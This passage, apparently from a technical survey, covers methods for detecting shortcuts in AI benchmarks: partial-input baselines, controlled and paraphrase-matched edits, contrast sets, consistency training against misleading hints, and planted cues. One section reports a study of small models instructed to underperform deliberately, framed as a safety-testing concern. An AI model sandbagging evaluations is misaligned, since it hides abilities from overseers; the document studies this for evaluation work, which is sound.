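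Some of this success comes from patterns in a test and some from general knowledge. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate the two by using both forms of the partial-input test on the same model. They first ask Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, to answer the questions without training on the test. They then split the test into five parts, train the model on the text and answers of four, score it on the fifth, and rotate until every question has a score. The improvement measures how much the model can learn from patterns in the test.

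On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms shown in videos, training raised Qwen2-7B's score from 24.7 to 42.7. The questions come from templates, and more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. On MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with images, training made almost no difference (34.2 before and 33.6 after). But GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing an image, probably because of its broad knowledge of the subjects. Prompting a small untrained model would therefore not have revealed the problem with VSI-Bench, and training one would not have revealed the problem with MMMU.

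The patterns matter most for claims about training. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that accepts video input, on 10,000 questions from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who reported only the first figure would appear to have taught the model a great deal about space, even though nearly all of that improvement was possible without the video.

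Even one baseline per test can be too coarse, because averaging across tasks hides which ones depend on the hidden input and which don't. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from thirteen tasks. Scores on three barely changed, while scores on others fell by up to 60 points. On a multiple-choice version of a volume task with a fixed layout, Gemma4-31B scored 100% without any image.

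### Whether the model uses the cue

A good score on partial input shows that the test contains a cue to the answer, but not that a model given the whole input relies on it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) attributes this objection to Srikanth and Rudinger, who proposed in 2022 to test for such reliance by changing the input and checking whether the model's answer changes.

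A poor score on partial input doesn't prove much either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of the SNLI sentence-pair dataset with one code word in each sentence. The two words together revealed the label, but neither did alone. A classifier that saw one sentence could do no better than chance, while one that saw both could use the code words to label every pair correctly without understanding the sentences.

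They then looked for cues of this kind in the real dataset. A classifier that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so the classifier now solved 15% of the items that had seemed free of cues. In one of them, that noun was "camera" and the second sentence was "The young boy is crying." The noun is almost no evidence of whether the boy is crying, but children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling, so the classifier correctly chose "contradiction".

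In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) test both whether a cue exists and whether it is used. They study benchmarks in which a language model, the judge, reads the record of a failed AI agent's steps (its trajectory) and must identify the step that caused the failure. A good judge should compare the suspect step with the others. For instance, if an agent says that a book is ready to put away, only an earlier step can show that it never found the book.

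To check whether the answer key requires such comparisons, Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step separately and picks the one with the highest score. On 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays text games, the classifier found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs. An even simpler rule, which ignored the wording and picked the last step with any written reasoning, was right in 310 runs. It worked because the benchmark's designers had created each failure by inserting an error into a run and letting it continue, and the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error.

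Xu and Gao then moved this cue without moving the error by having another model write plausible reasoning for all the later steps, so that the reasoning ran to the end of each trajectory. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. Together, they had correctly placed the error at the old stopping point 361 times, and none of those answers moved to the new one. Judges trained on ALFAgent's answer key had scored 99.7–100%, but after the same edit two small ones lost 98 and 99 points, and two larger ones lost 36 and 31.

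The larger judges started as Qwen3-8B, which lost only 4.5 points from the same edit before training. The cue was already in the benchmark, but the model came to depend on it only when it trained on the answers. A partial-input test can't detect this difference, because its result is the same before and after training.

Counting only the answers that followed the cue would have missed the trained judges' reliance on where the reasoning stops. When the stopping point moved, at most 8.4% of their answers at the old point moved to the new one. Their other mistakes fell elsewhere after the error, mostly near the end. An evaluator should therefore measure the loss of accuracy as well.

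Xu and Gao also make paired comparisons between judges and restricted classifiers, counting the runs that only the judge gets right as its gains and those that only the classifier gets right as its losses. On AFTraj, another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that sees one step at a time each got 82 of 163 runs right. Only 36 of these were the same runs, so GPT-4.1 had 46 gains and 46 losses. Its gains were 57% of the runs the classifier missed, which is a good sign that it does something the classifier can't. The tie depends on the mix of failures in AFTraj, since the classifier was 17.6 points ahead on errors that the designers had inserted and 34.5 points behind on errors that agents had made themselves.

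Reporting a model's gains over a simple guess without its losses can be just as misleading. On 168 runs of an agent that searches videos, GPT-4.1 found 27 (60%) of the errors that always guessing the final step would miss. But it missed 39 that the guess would have found, so it scored 7.1 points lower overall.

Some of these benchmarks have labels that may be unreliable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replaying the runs could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When few failures have such a step, the labelled step is nearly always the one where the agent gave up, so a rule that picks the last step nearly always matches the label. On the failures with a confirmed step, rules based on position did little better than chance. On the remaining failures, a judge that disagrees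 with the label may not be making a mistake.

### Wrong answers that only look deliberate

Hiding the question can sometimes show what a model does when it sees the question. The best way to tell is to compare its answers with and without the question, rather than its scores. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, gave two small models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, 2,000 ten-option questions with various instructions to answer badly. Deliberate underperformance matters for safety testing because it could hide a dangerous ability.

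One instruction asked the model to work out the most likely answer and then choose a different one. Llama-3-8B chose the ninth option, I, on 99.9% of the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B chose it on 87.4%. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 38.4% to 9.9%, but a constant answer scores about 10% on a ten-option test, so the drop doesn't show that the model worked out the likely answers and avoided them. When Cacioli sent both models a prompt with the answer format and no question, they chose I every time, so Llama-3-8B's answers were almost the same with or without a question.

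Cacioli also checked whether accuracy still depended on question difficulty. A correlation near zero suggests that the model ignored the content, and under this instruction the correlation was −0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B and +0.07 for Llama-3-8B. The slight positive value for Llama-3-8B may come from answer position. When answering honestly, the models did somewhat worse on questions whose correct answer came late in the list, so questions with the correct answer at option I would count as harder. Llama-3-8B got these questions right under the instruction.

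However, a model can strongly favour one answer position while its answers still depend on the questions. Given a plain instruction to underperform, the two models put 50% and 64% of their answers in one position, yet the correlation with difficulty was still about −0.37 for both. A gate based only on position would have rejected these answers.

The correlation was negative because the models still did better on easy questions. A model that recognised right answers and avoided them would do worst on the questions it found easy, which would make the correlation positive. These models were therefore reading the content but not reliably using it to avoid the right answer. Cacioli tested only two related models, both in compressed form, and only one of the instructions had two steps, so the results don't show how a larger model would respond. They do show that a low score is poor evidence of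 deliberate avoidance until the evaluator has compared it with the model's default.

### Knowledge or shortcut

People also disagree about whether answering from the options is cheating. A lawyer who rejects three statements because they misstate the law has used legal knowledge, even if she never saw the question. On the Ukrainian exam, the models with large excesses were also among the strongest when they saw the questions, which fits this account. However, the exam is supposed to test whether candidates can apply the law to a question, and recognising a true statement is only part of that.

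*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined 180 pieces of written reasoning from models that saw only the answer options. One of its authors sorted them into five groups by strategy. Only one strategy, using shallow cues, bypasses what the items were meant to test. In the other four, models recalled facts, named properties of the options, spotted false statements, or guessed the missing question and answered it.

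*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction as a gate. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) answer each item from the options alone, then guess the question. BenchMarker flags an item only if the majority answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, requiring this mismatch reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%.

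The 6% figure assumes that the models' stated reasoning reflects how they chose their answers. A model could pick an answer from a shallow cue and then invent a question to fit, and if the options make the topic obvious, the invented question may well match the hidden one. Asadi and colleagues found something similar with images, where models often described a picture that would justify their answer instead of mentioning the shortcut. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* checked the models' reasoning for faithfulness first, which makes its five strategies more credible, but a matching question is still weaker evidence than a controlled edit.

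BenchMarker may also flag items by chance. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two would be right about 16% of the time. BenchMarker flags 12% of MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, so that figure is not clear evidence of a shortcut. The 31% it flags in HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending for a passage, is more convincing, because even three models that always made the same guess would be right only 25% of the time.

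Other results in the same study suggest that the flagged items do little harm. Across twelve tests, ten models averaged 0.77 on both flagged and unflagged items, and removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking. If those items gave away their answers, the models should have scored higher on them. Repeating each trial with the options in a new order, as Ovcharov did, would help separate real shortcuts from lucky guesses.

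### Filtering, subtracting and redesigning

Evaluators who want to keep an existing test usually filter it. Balepur and colleagues use a majority vote of three models, which depends less on one model's weaknesses than using Haiku alone. But the vote keeps any question that only the strongest model can solve without the full input, and results from the Ukrainian exam suggest there can be many of these. Asadi and colleagues filter more strictly, deleting every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. This removed about three quarters of each of the three tests they cleaned.

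Much of that loss was probably unnecessary. If three models each guessed independently once on a five-option question, at least one would be right on 49% of clean items. On MicroVQA, a five-option microscopy test, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the surviving questions even with the images, down from 61.5% before filtering and below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter seems to have left mainly questions that are very hard or misleading. Rejecting an item only when at least one of the three models answers it correctly in five or more of eight shuffled trials would still catch items that only one model can solve, and would reject only about 3% of clean five-option items.

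Every filter should be compared with deleting the same number of questions at random, as Brown and colleagues do. They removed 54% of VSI-Bench using hand-written rules about the answers. For the model trained on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random deletion left it at 12.4. On MMMU, where they had found little for a model to learn, an automated filter widened another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5. That increase was well within the range that random deletions produced, so it is not evidence that the filter worked.

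None of these filters protects a test against later models. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller test, but he found no version of the procedure that protected the exam against a model stronger than the one used to filter it.

Evaluators can instead leave the test unchanged, publish each model's score without the question or image, and subtract it from the model's full-input score. Ovcharov recommends publishing the score without that input, corrected for habit, next to the main result. Asadi and colleagues want evaluators to report how much the image changes the score. This approach works for new models because evaluators can measure this score again for each one.

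However, subtracting the score without the questions from the score with them can be unfair to strong models. On the filtered Ukrainian exam, GPT-5.6 scores 0.958 with the questions and 0.515 without them, a difference of 0.443. The difference for DeepSeek R1 is 0.411. Subtraction shrinks GPT-5.6's lead from 29 points to 3, largely because GPT-5.6 had less room to improve. Dividing each difference by the room available (one minus the score without the questions) gives 0.91 for GPT-5.6 and 0.55 for DeepSeek R1. This method assumes that seeing the question never turns a right answer into a wrong one, but it compares models with very different baselines more fairly.

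Redesigning the items deals with the cause, but it is easy to overdo. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in 197 items with correct answers to other questions, so that every option was a true statement of law. Sonnet's score without the question fell from 0.386 to 0.168, while its score with the question fell only from 0.792 to 0.746. The score without the question may have fallen so far below the 0.25 expected from guessing partly because he chose replacements similar to the question, which gave the three wrong options a common theme and made the right one look out of place.

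The new set seems less exploitable than the old one, though Ovcharov considers them equally exploitable because someone could avoid whatever Sonnet picks. Choosing at random among the other three options would score about 0.277, only 3 points above guessing, compared with 14 for the original items. A model that learned to look for the odd one out could score higher, so the new items still need their own baseline.

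When a language model writes the wrong options for a test, some of them can be correct. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, used a language model this way, and BenchMarker found that the share of items with a "wrong" option that is actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one item the right answer is "zero" and a supposedly wrong option is "does not change", which means the same thing. Scores fell partly because the models being tested had to choose between two right answers on some items.

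Changing the format works better where the subject allows it. LEXam, a collection of Swiss law exams, has 1,655 four-option items whose options only point to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii", so the options alone give a model nothing to recognise. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 0.228 without the question, compared with 0.808 and 0.642 with it. Hiding the image in visual tests can produce similarly low scores. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered only 1–9% of the questions correctly without the image. These results rule out shortcuts only in the part of the item that the models could see. Neither test would detect a cue that needs both the question and the options, like the paired code words that Feng and colleagues planted.

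## Tests that change one feature at a time

When a partial-input test has revealed a cue, an evaluator can check whether a model relies on it by making a controlled edit, which changes only one feature of an item. The model's answer should stay the same if she edits the cue, but if she edits the substance so that a different answer becomes correct, the model should switch to that answer.

Suppose an item reads: "A recipe for four people uses 200 g of rice. How much do six people need? I think it's 300 g." The options are 250 g, 300 g, 350 g and 400 g. The user's guess is the cue, and in this version it is right.

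| Version | Right answer | Model that repeats the hint | Model that always picks the second option | Model that does the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: six people, hint of 300 g | 300 g | 300 g | 300 g | 300 g |
| Cue edit: six people, hint of 350 g | 300 g | 350 g | 300 g | 300 g |
| Substance edit: eight people, hint of 300 g | 400 g | 300 g | 300 g | 400 g |

All three models answer the original question correctly. The model that repeats the hint fails the cue edit, but the model that always picks the second option passes, because a cue edit can't catch a model that never changes its answer. Both fail the substance edit. The model that repeats the hint fails only because the hint stays at 300 g. If the evaluator had changed the hint to 400 g along with the number of people, that model would have been right.

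### Requiring every version to be right

Matt Gardner and colleagues made this kind of test popular in 2020 under the name "contrast sets". People who know a dataset well change its test items by hand in small ways that usually change the right answer. A model gets credit for an item only if it answers the original and every variant correctly.

This rule is hard to pass with a shortcut. The model that repeats hints would score one out of three on the recipe item if each version counted separately, but it scores zero under the strict rule. A model that guesses among four options gets all four versions of an item right only 0.4% of the time.

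However, a sound but imperfect model also scores much lower when it must get every version of an item right. If it is right with probability p on each of k versions, and its errors are independent, it passes an item with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.9, that is 0.66 for four versions and 0.35 for ten. A threshold of 0.80 would reject this model on both tests.

Errors are rarely independent, which makes the score harder to predict but more informative. A model with 0.9 accuracy on each of four versions could pass 90% of the items if it fails every version of the same 10%, or as few as 60% if no item contains more than one of its errors. The first pattern suggests gaps in the model's knowledge, and the second suggests that small changes to an item cause its errors.

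The evaluator therefore can't use the same threshold for a test with three variants per item and a test with nine. One way to set the threshold is to give the model the same number of harmless rewordings of each item and apply the same rule. If the model gets every rewording right on 70% of items but every test variant right on only 40%, its ordinary inconsistency doesn't explain the gap. The test variants also have to be no harder than the original questions, or the gap will partly reflect difficulty.

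### Altered benchmark questions

Mancoridis and Hitzig had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, edit questions from five existing benchmarks. In one test, a model edits a question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then solves its own question. In another, it edits the question so that the option just before the original answer becomes correct. For example, if London is listed just before Paris, the model could change "What is the capital of France?" to "What is the capital of England?"

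The results vary a lot between models and between edits. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 with "none of the above" and 0.26 with the previous option. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and 0.47 on the same two edits. The standard errors are about 0.16, so GPT-5.2's score with "none of the above" can't be distinguished from guessing. Gemini's lead on that edit is probably real, but GPT-5.2's lead on the other could easily be due to chance.

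These scores don't separate errors in writing the questions from errors in solving them. If GPT-5.2 wrote a new question to which one of the old options was still the right answer, its correct answer would be marked wrong. It may also habitually avoid "none of the above". Adding that option to the unedited question, where it is wrong, would help measure this habit.

Mancoridis and Hitzig draw the questions before running any model. When one of their gates excludes a question, they record the exclusion and do not replace the question, so it is clear how many were lost. But excluding questions that a model originally got wrong has two effects that evaluators have to account for.

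If a gate keeps only the questions a model answered correctly, the model's score on edited versions will fall even if the edits make the questions no harder. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets about 70 right, and the gate keeps those 70. Ten of them were lucky guesses, and the model will guess correctly again on only two or three of those. Its accuracy therefore falls from 100% to about 89%. An evaluator can estimate this fall by applying the same gate and then asking paraphrased versions of the questions it kept.

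The gate can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Model A gets all the easy ones and 40 hard ones right, while Model B gets only the easy ones right. After an edit, each model still answers 95% of its easy questions correctly, and A still answers 70% of its hard ones correctly. A's score is then 84% and B's is 95%, so B looks more robust even though A did just as well on the easy questions, the only ones B could answer. Restricting the comparison to questions that both models got right would give a tie, but it would measure robustness only on easy questions.

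The gates also leave one shortcut open. Four of the study's twelve tests ask the model to write an answer with a certain kind of explanation, such as a correct or incomplete one, and then judge whether it did so. The consistent verdict is "yes" in all four, so a model that approves everything would get a perfect score on these tests. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from this tendency to agree. Their main result is that more self-consistent models also reproduce more of the medical mistakes that clinicians had identified, and a tendency to agree might contribute to both. A simple cue edit to check for this would be to reverse the wording of half the items so that "no" becomes the consistent verdict.

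### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Even a careful edit changes more than its target. Replacing "he" with "she" in a patient's notes changes the wording as well as the patient's gender, and many models change some of their answers after any rewording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should make no difference. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions when they swapped the gender, and on 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. The 0.8-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% by itself is not good evidence of gender bias. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small difference that is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.04).

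The paraphrase has to be about as large as the edit. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that Llama 3.1 8B changed rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. A mismatch in size would therefore make an edit look more or less influential than it is. To avoid this, they had GPT-5.2 paraphrase each item while changing the same share of tokens as the edit, to within half a percentage point where possible. In one patient's message, the gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

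They then compare the model's probabilities for each possible answer across the three texts. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For each item i, the excess is

Δᵢ = JSD(original, edited) − JSD(original, paraphrased)

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on the original text, 0.85 after the edit and 0.93 after the paraphrase. The divergence from the original is about 0.021 for the edit and 0.001 for the paraphrase, so the excess is 0.020. Dividing the average excess over all items by its standard error gives a t statistic, and the edit passes if t is positive and large enough.

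The flip rate, the share of items on which the model's final answer changes, gives only one number per dataset. For this measure, Yang and colleagues resample the items at random 1,000 times, keeping each item's edit and paraphrase together. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the edit flips no more answers than the paraphrase.

### What survived in MedPerturb

Yang and colleagues used this method to re-examine MedPerturb, a 2025 dataset whose creators had reported that changes of gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Each of its 100 patient descriptions comes with three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient can manage at home, needs a visit, and needs resources such as laboratory tests. Four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add uncertain language ("maybe", "I think"), or add colourful language ("really", exclamation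 marks). The three questions, four edits, two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change give 120 tests.

Only 5 of the 120 tests passed after correction for multiple testing, all of them for the colourful-language edit on the smaller model. The five measures describe the same outputs, so the 120 tests do not represent 120 separate effects. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 2 passed on at least one measure.

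The null result is most convincing for gender. On every question and for both models, swapping the patient's gender changed at most one more answer in 100 than paraphrasing did, so the effect was small, not just too uncertain to pass the test. Yang and colleagues also checked that their method can detect a strong effect. When they asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did.

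The result for colourful language is less clear, because these edits often change so much text that GPT-5.2 couldn't write a paraphrase that changed as much. Among edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the size tolerance, and the rest changed too little. When a paraphrase changes too little, the edit's effect looks larger than it is. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, since half of the paraphrases for colourful language reached at least 97% of their target size, but they advise some caution.

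Many more effects would have passed a looser comparison. Instead of paraphrasing a prompt, an evaluator can repeat it unchanged and check whether an edit changes the model's answers more than repetition does. Yang and colleagues call this a self-consistency reference. With ten samples per prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations exceeded it, but 12 of those 14 failed every test against the paraphrases. Repetition measures only the randomness in how a model picks its words, not its sensitivity to wording. The 12 failures probably overstate the difference between the references, because the comparison with paraphrases also uses different statistics and a more demanding test.

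### Small shifts and consistent directions

Flip rates miss many changes because they count only changes in the final answer. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the model still answers "yes". In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures that compare probabilities item by item detected moderate effects almost every time in some conditions where the flip rate rarely detected them.

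The problem gets worse when one answer dominates. Llama 3.1 8B said "yes" to the MedPerturb question about resources for 99 of the 100 patients. In simulations of this case, two of the measures based on final answers detected nothing, however large the simulated effect, so the right verdict for those measures on this question is "not testable".

Sensitive measures create the opposite risk, that an effect passes even though it hardly matters. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B decide whether 4,472 short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 more answers per 100 than paraphrasing did. But changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a highly statistically significant shift. The model's log-odds have a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20 on this task, so the shift almost never changes its answer. The shift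 is good evidence that the model associates gender with occupation, but weak evidence that the association affects many of its decisions here. The evaluator has to set the gate's margin according to which of these claims they want to make.

The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Suppose that changing the name on a loan application lowers every applicant's score by 2 points, while a paraphrase raises half of the scores by 2 and lowers the other half by 2. The average size of the change is 2 points in both cases, so a test based on size would miss that only the name change lowers the average score. For the biographies, Yang and colleagues account for direction by giving each swap a sign and estimating the average shift in that direction.

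DiscrimEval tests decisions, such as whether to approve a request, by varying the subject's age, race or gender. On Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. None of the 14 demographic changes passed the comparison with paraphrases. But the five measures in that comparison don't distinguish edits that made "yes" more likely from edits that made it less likely, so a consistent preference could have failed the comparison. Comparing the average signed shifts from edits and paraphrases would be a better test of discrimination.

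Paraphrases may also change the meaning of a text, which is a different worry about the paraphrase baseline. In a medical note, a small change of wording can make a symptom sound more serious. The baseline would then include some real effects of meaning, and the gate would reject effects that it should accept. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a failure as a sign that an edit is indistinguishable from a paraphrase, not that it has no effect. The more sensitive measures also need the model's answer probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

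Most of the models in the study are fairly old, and newer ones differ widely in how much wording affects them. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered four recent models a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game or a smaller sure payment. They estimated the payment at which each model was indifferent, and repeated this with 37 rewordings of the prompt. With the most variable fifth of the rewordings excluded, the payment moved by up to 0.86 tokens for Claude Opus 5 but by 0.004 or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. (Their text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but their figures show it was the least stable.) This is only one gamble, and wording will hardly affect a model that simply calculates the expected value. Still, the gap is large enough that an evaluator shouldn't use one model's paraphrase baseline for another.

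### Hints that are sometimes right

A model that ignores every hint passes every cue edit, but developers don't always want that. Consistency training teaches a model to answer a question the same way with and without a cue such as "I believe the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four versions of the method, using the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. They then counted how often a wrong hint made a model switch to the hinted answer on questions it had answered correctly without a hint.

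| What the training tries to keep the same | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No consistency training | 0.490 | 0.555 |
| Output tokens (BCT) | 0.116 | 0.350 |
| Internal activations (ACT) | 0.241 | 0.236 |
| Attention patterns (AttCT) | 0.257 | 0.274 |
| How often the model gives the hinted answer (RMCT) | 0.091 | 0.042 |

All four methods work by this measure. But Gupta and colleagues also gave the models correct hints, and those lost about as much influence as the wrong ones. A model may follow hints more readily when it is unsure, so the fairest comparison uses the same questions for both kinds of hint. On questions the models got wrong by themselves, they followed each kind more than half the time before training and much less often afterwards. Across the four methods, the drop for correct hints ranged from 0.02 smaller to 0.07 larger than the drop for wrong ones.

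The training did little to reward distinguishing correct hints from wrong ones. Ignoring a hint always satisfied the training objective, and 80% of the hints in the training data were wrong. Even when a hint was correct, BCT trained the model to repeat the answer it had given without the hint. For Gemma, that answer differed from the hint on 144 of the 239 questions with correct hints. Using the correct answers to choose the training targets didn't solve the problem, because the models then became less resistant to wrong hints as well.

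Gupta and colleagues call a method selective if it reduces the influence of wrong hints by at least 0.05 and the influence of correct ones by no more than half as much. Whether this standard is reasonable depends on what the model knows. A hint such as "I believe the answer is B" contains no evidence, so a model with no idea of the answer can't tell a good hint from a bad one. A model with partial knowledge might recognise the right option once a hint points to it, and the original models did follow correct hints more often than wrong ones. The result therefore counts against the claim that training taught a model to judge hints, but not against the narrower claim that training made it harder to mislead.

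Even the narrower claim depends on where the hint appears. In training, the hint always came before the question. On test items with the hint in that position, each method cut how often the model followed wrong hints by 80–100%. When the hint came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT cut it by only 14–28%. A test that moved the hint but always kept it wrong would reveal this weakness but not the drop in following correct hints, and a test that also left the hint in its training position would reveal neither problem.

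Gemma trained with RMCT seemed less affected by hints in new positions, but much of this came from a bias towards answering D, which it chose on 54% of questions without a hint. A model with such a bias looks resistant to any hint that names another letter. Gupta and colleagues therefore recounted, treating every wrong answer as following the hint and leaving out questions whose correct answer was the letter the model chose most often. RMCT then reduced hint-following by only 18% when the hint came just after the options, compared with 36% for BCT. RMCT on Llama didn't show this bias and remained the method least affected by the hint's position.

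Another control tests how much of the improvement depends on consistency training. Gupta and colleagues trained the models on the same target answers as BCT, but without hints in the prompts. For the hint used in BCT's training, this achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in hint-following on Gemma, but it made Llama follow hints more. Claims about the benefit of consistency training should therefore be based on a comparison with a model that has had this ordinary training.

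They wrote down their predictions before each experiment. One was that every method would make Llama follow untrained kinds of cue less. This gate had no margin, so any reduction would pass, however small. BCT reduced how often Llama followed these cues by 0.0005, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.040 to a rise of 0.039, and the prediction counts as correct.

### Whether the score matches the answer

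All these comparisons assume that the evaluator has read the model's answers correctly. Gupta and colleagues first used a common shortcut, skipping generation and taking the letter with the highest probability as the first token. That letter differed from Llama's written answer on 6.9% of prompts before training, 11.6% after ACT and 19.7% after BCT.

Llama often writes "(B)" instead of "B", and the scoring method had ignored the single token in its vocabulary that combines the bracket and letter. The resulting error grew with training, so it looked like an effect of training. BCT appeared to make Llama more likely to follow kinds of cue that were not used in the training, but this effect disappeared when the written answers were scored.

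Adding the missing tokens wasn't enough, because the method summed the probabilities of all the ways to write each letter, whereas the model writes the single most likely token. If two ways of writing A have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.20, and one way of writing B has 0.40, the sum favours A but the model writes B. The revised rule therefore uses the most likely form of each letter.

They also added a gate that accepts a scoring method for a trained model only if it agrees with that model's written answers on at least 97% of the test prompts. All 24 trained versions of Llama passed with the corrected method. On Gemma, where they had kept the summed scoring method for some measurements, 8 of 33 trained versions failed, with agreement as low as 95.6%, and they rescored those 8 with the corrected method. They adopted the gate only after seeing the disagreement, but it gives them much less room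 to favour a result than a gate on the results themselves would, because it checks only whether two readings of the same answer match.

A 97% threshold still allows an error of up to 3 points, which is larger than some of the effects in the study. Gupta and colleagues avoid this error in their main test results by scoring written answers, and use the faster method only where they need the model's internal state or a very large number of prompts. They didn't run the gate on every model they scored with the faster method, so some of the results on the position of hints depend on the assumption that repeated training runs behave alike.

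## Experiments with planted shortcuts

A planted shortcut is a cue that an evaluator puts into the data or task on purpose. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber hid code words in pairs of sentences, so they knew how a classifier could reach a perfect score. An evaluator can use the same method to test a gate. With ordinary data, she rarely knows whether a score came from a shortcut, so she can't tell whether the gate's verdict was right. Planting a shortcut gives her known cases to check the gate against.

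Suppose an evaluator trains 20 models on data with a planted cue and 20 on the same data without it, then applies a gate to all 40. If the gate passes 3 of the first group and rejects 2 of the second, its false-acceptance rate is 15% and its false-rejection rate is 10%. With so few models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 3–38% for false acceptance and 1–32% for false rejection.

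She also has to check that the first group learned the cue, because it is not a mistake for a gate to pass a model that ignored it. To run this kind of check, Filippova and Ebert (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", to some of the film reviews used to train a classifier. When both words appeared, their order determined the label. The trained classifier scored 100% on a test set where every review contained both words, while a classifier trained on the original reviews scored no better than chance, so the first classifier must have learned the planted rule.

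They then tested four methods that rank words by their influence on a prediction. The best method always put the two planted words at the top of its ranking (a precision of 1.00). The other three had precisions of 0.78, 0.71 and 0.31. Ordinary reviews would not have allowed this comparison, because the correct ranking for them is unknown.

### Breaking the link between cue and label

When a cue and the label always go together, a model that has learned the cue gives the same answers as one that has learned the task, and more test data of the same kind won't distinguish them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for step-by-step reasoning. A model can predict complete worked solutions perfectly and still fail on a subproblem given alone, because it has learned where the answer appears in the text and not how to work it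 out.

The evaluator therefore trains on data where the cue and label agree and tests on data where they don't. With film reviews and letter case, the design has four cells:

| | Lower case | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | Training | Test |
| Negative review | Test | Training |

In both test cells, letter case points to one label and the review's meaning to the other. Let L₁ be the model's average log-odds of answering "positive" for positive reviews in capitals, and L₂ the same for negative reviews in lower case. Then

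d = (L₁ − L₂) / 2

is above zero if the model mostly follows the meaning and below zero if it mostly follows letter case. If L₁ is −1 and L₂ is 3, d is −2 and the model has learned the cue. A general habit of answering "positive" would raise L₁ and L₂ equally, so it cancels out.

Repeating this with many pairs of features gives each feature a strength, much as chess ratings come from the results of games. The difference between two strengths predicts d for that pair. The evaluator can measure d by retraining the whole model or by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations. The probe can use activations averaged over the text or only those from just before the model answers.

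Experiments with small open-weight models suggest that these strengths predict which feature wins in most new pairs, but that probes and retrained models rank the features differently. Obvious properties of the whole text, such as its language, tend to be strong, while lying and sycophancy are among the weakest features. If the lies in a training set also share a writing style, a lie detector trained on it may learn the style instead. Naming the intended feature in the prompt often helps a retrained model learn it but does little for a probe.

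### Cues that match the label most of the time

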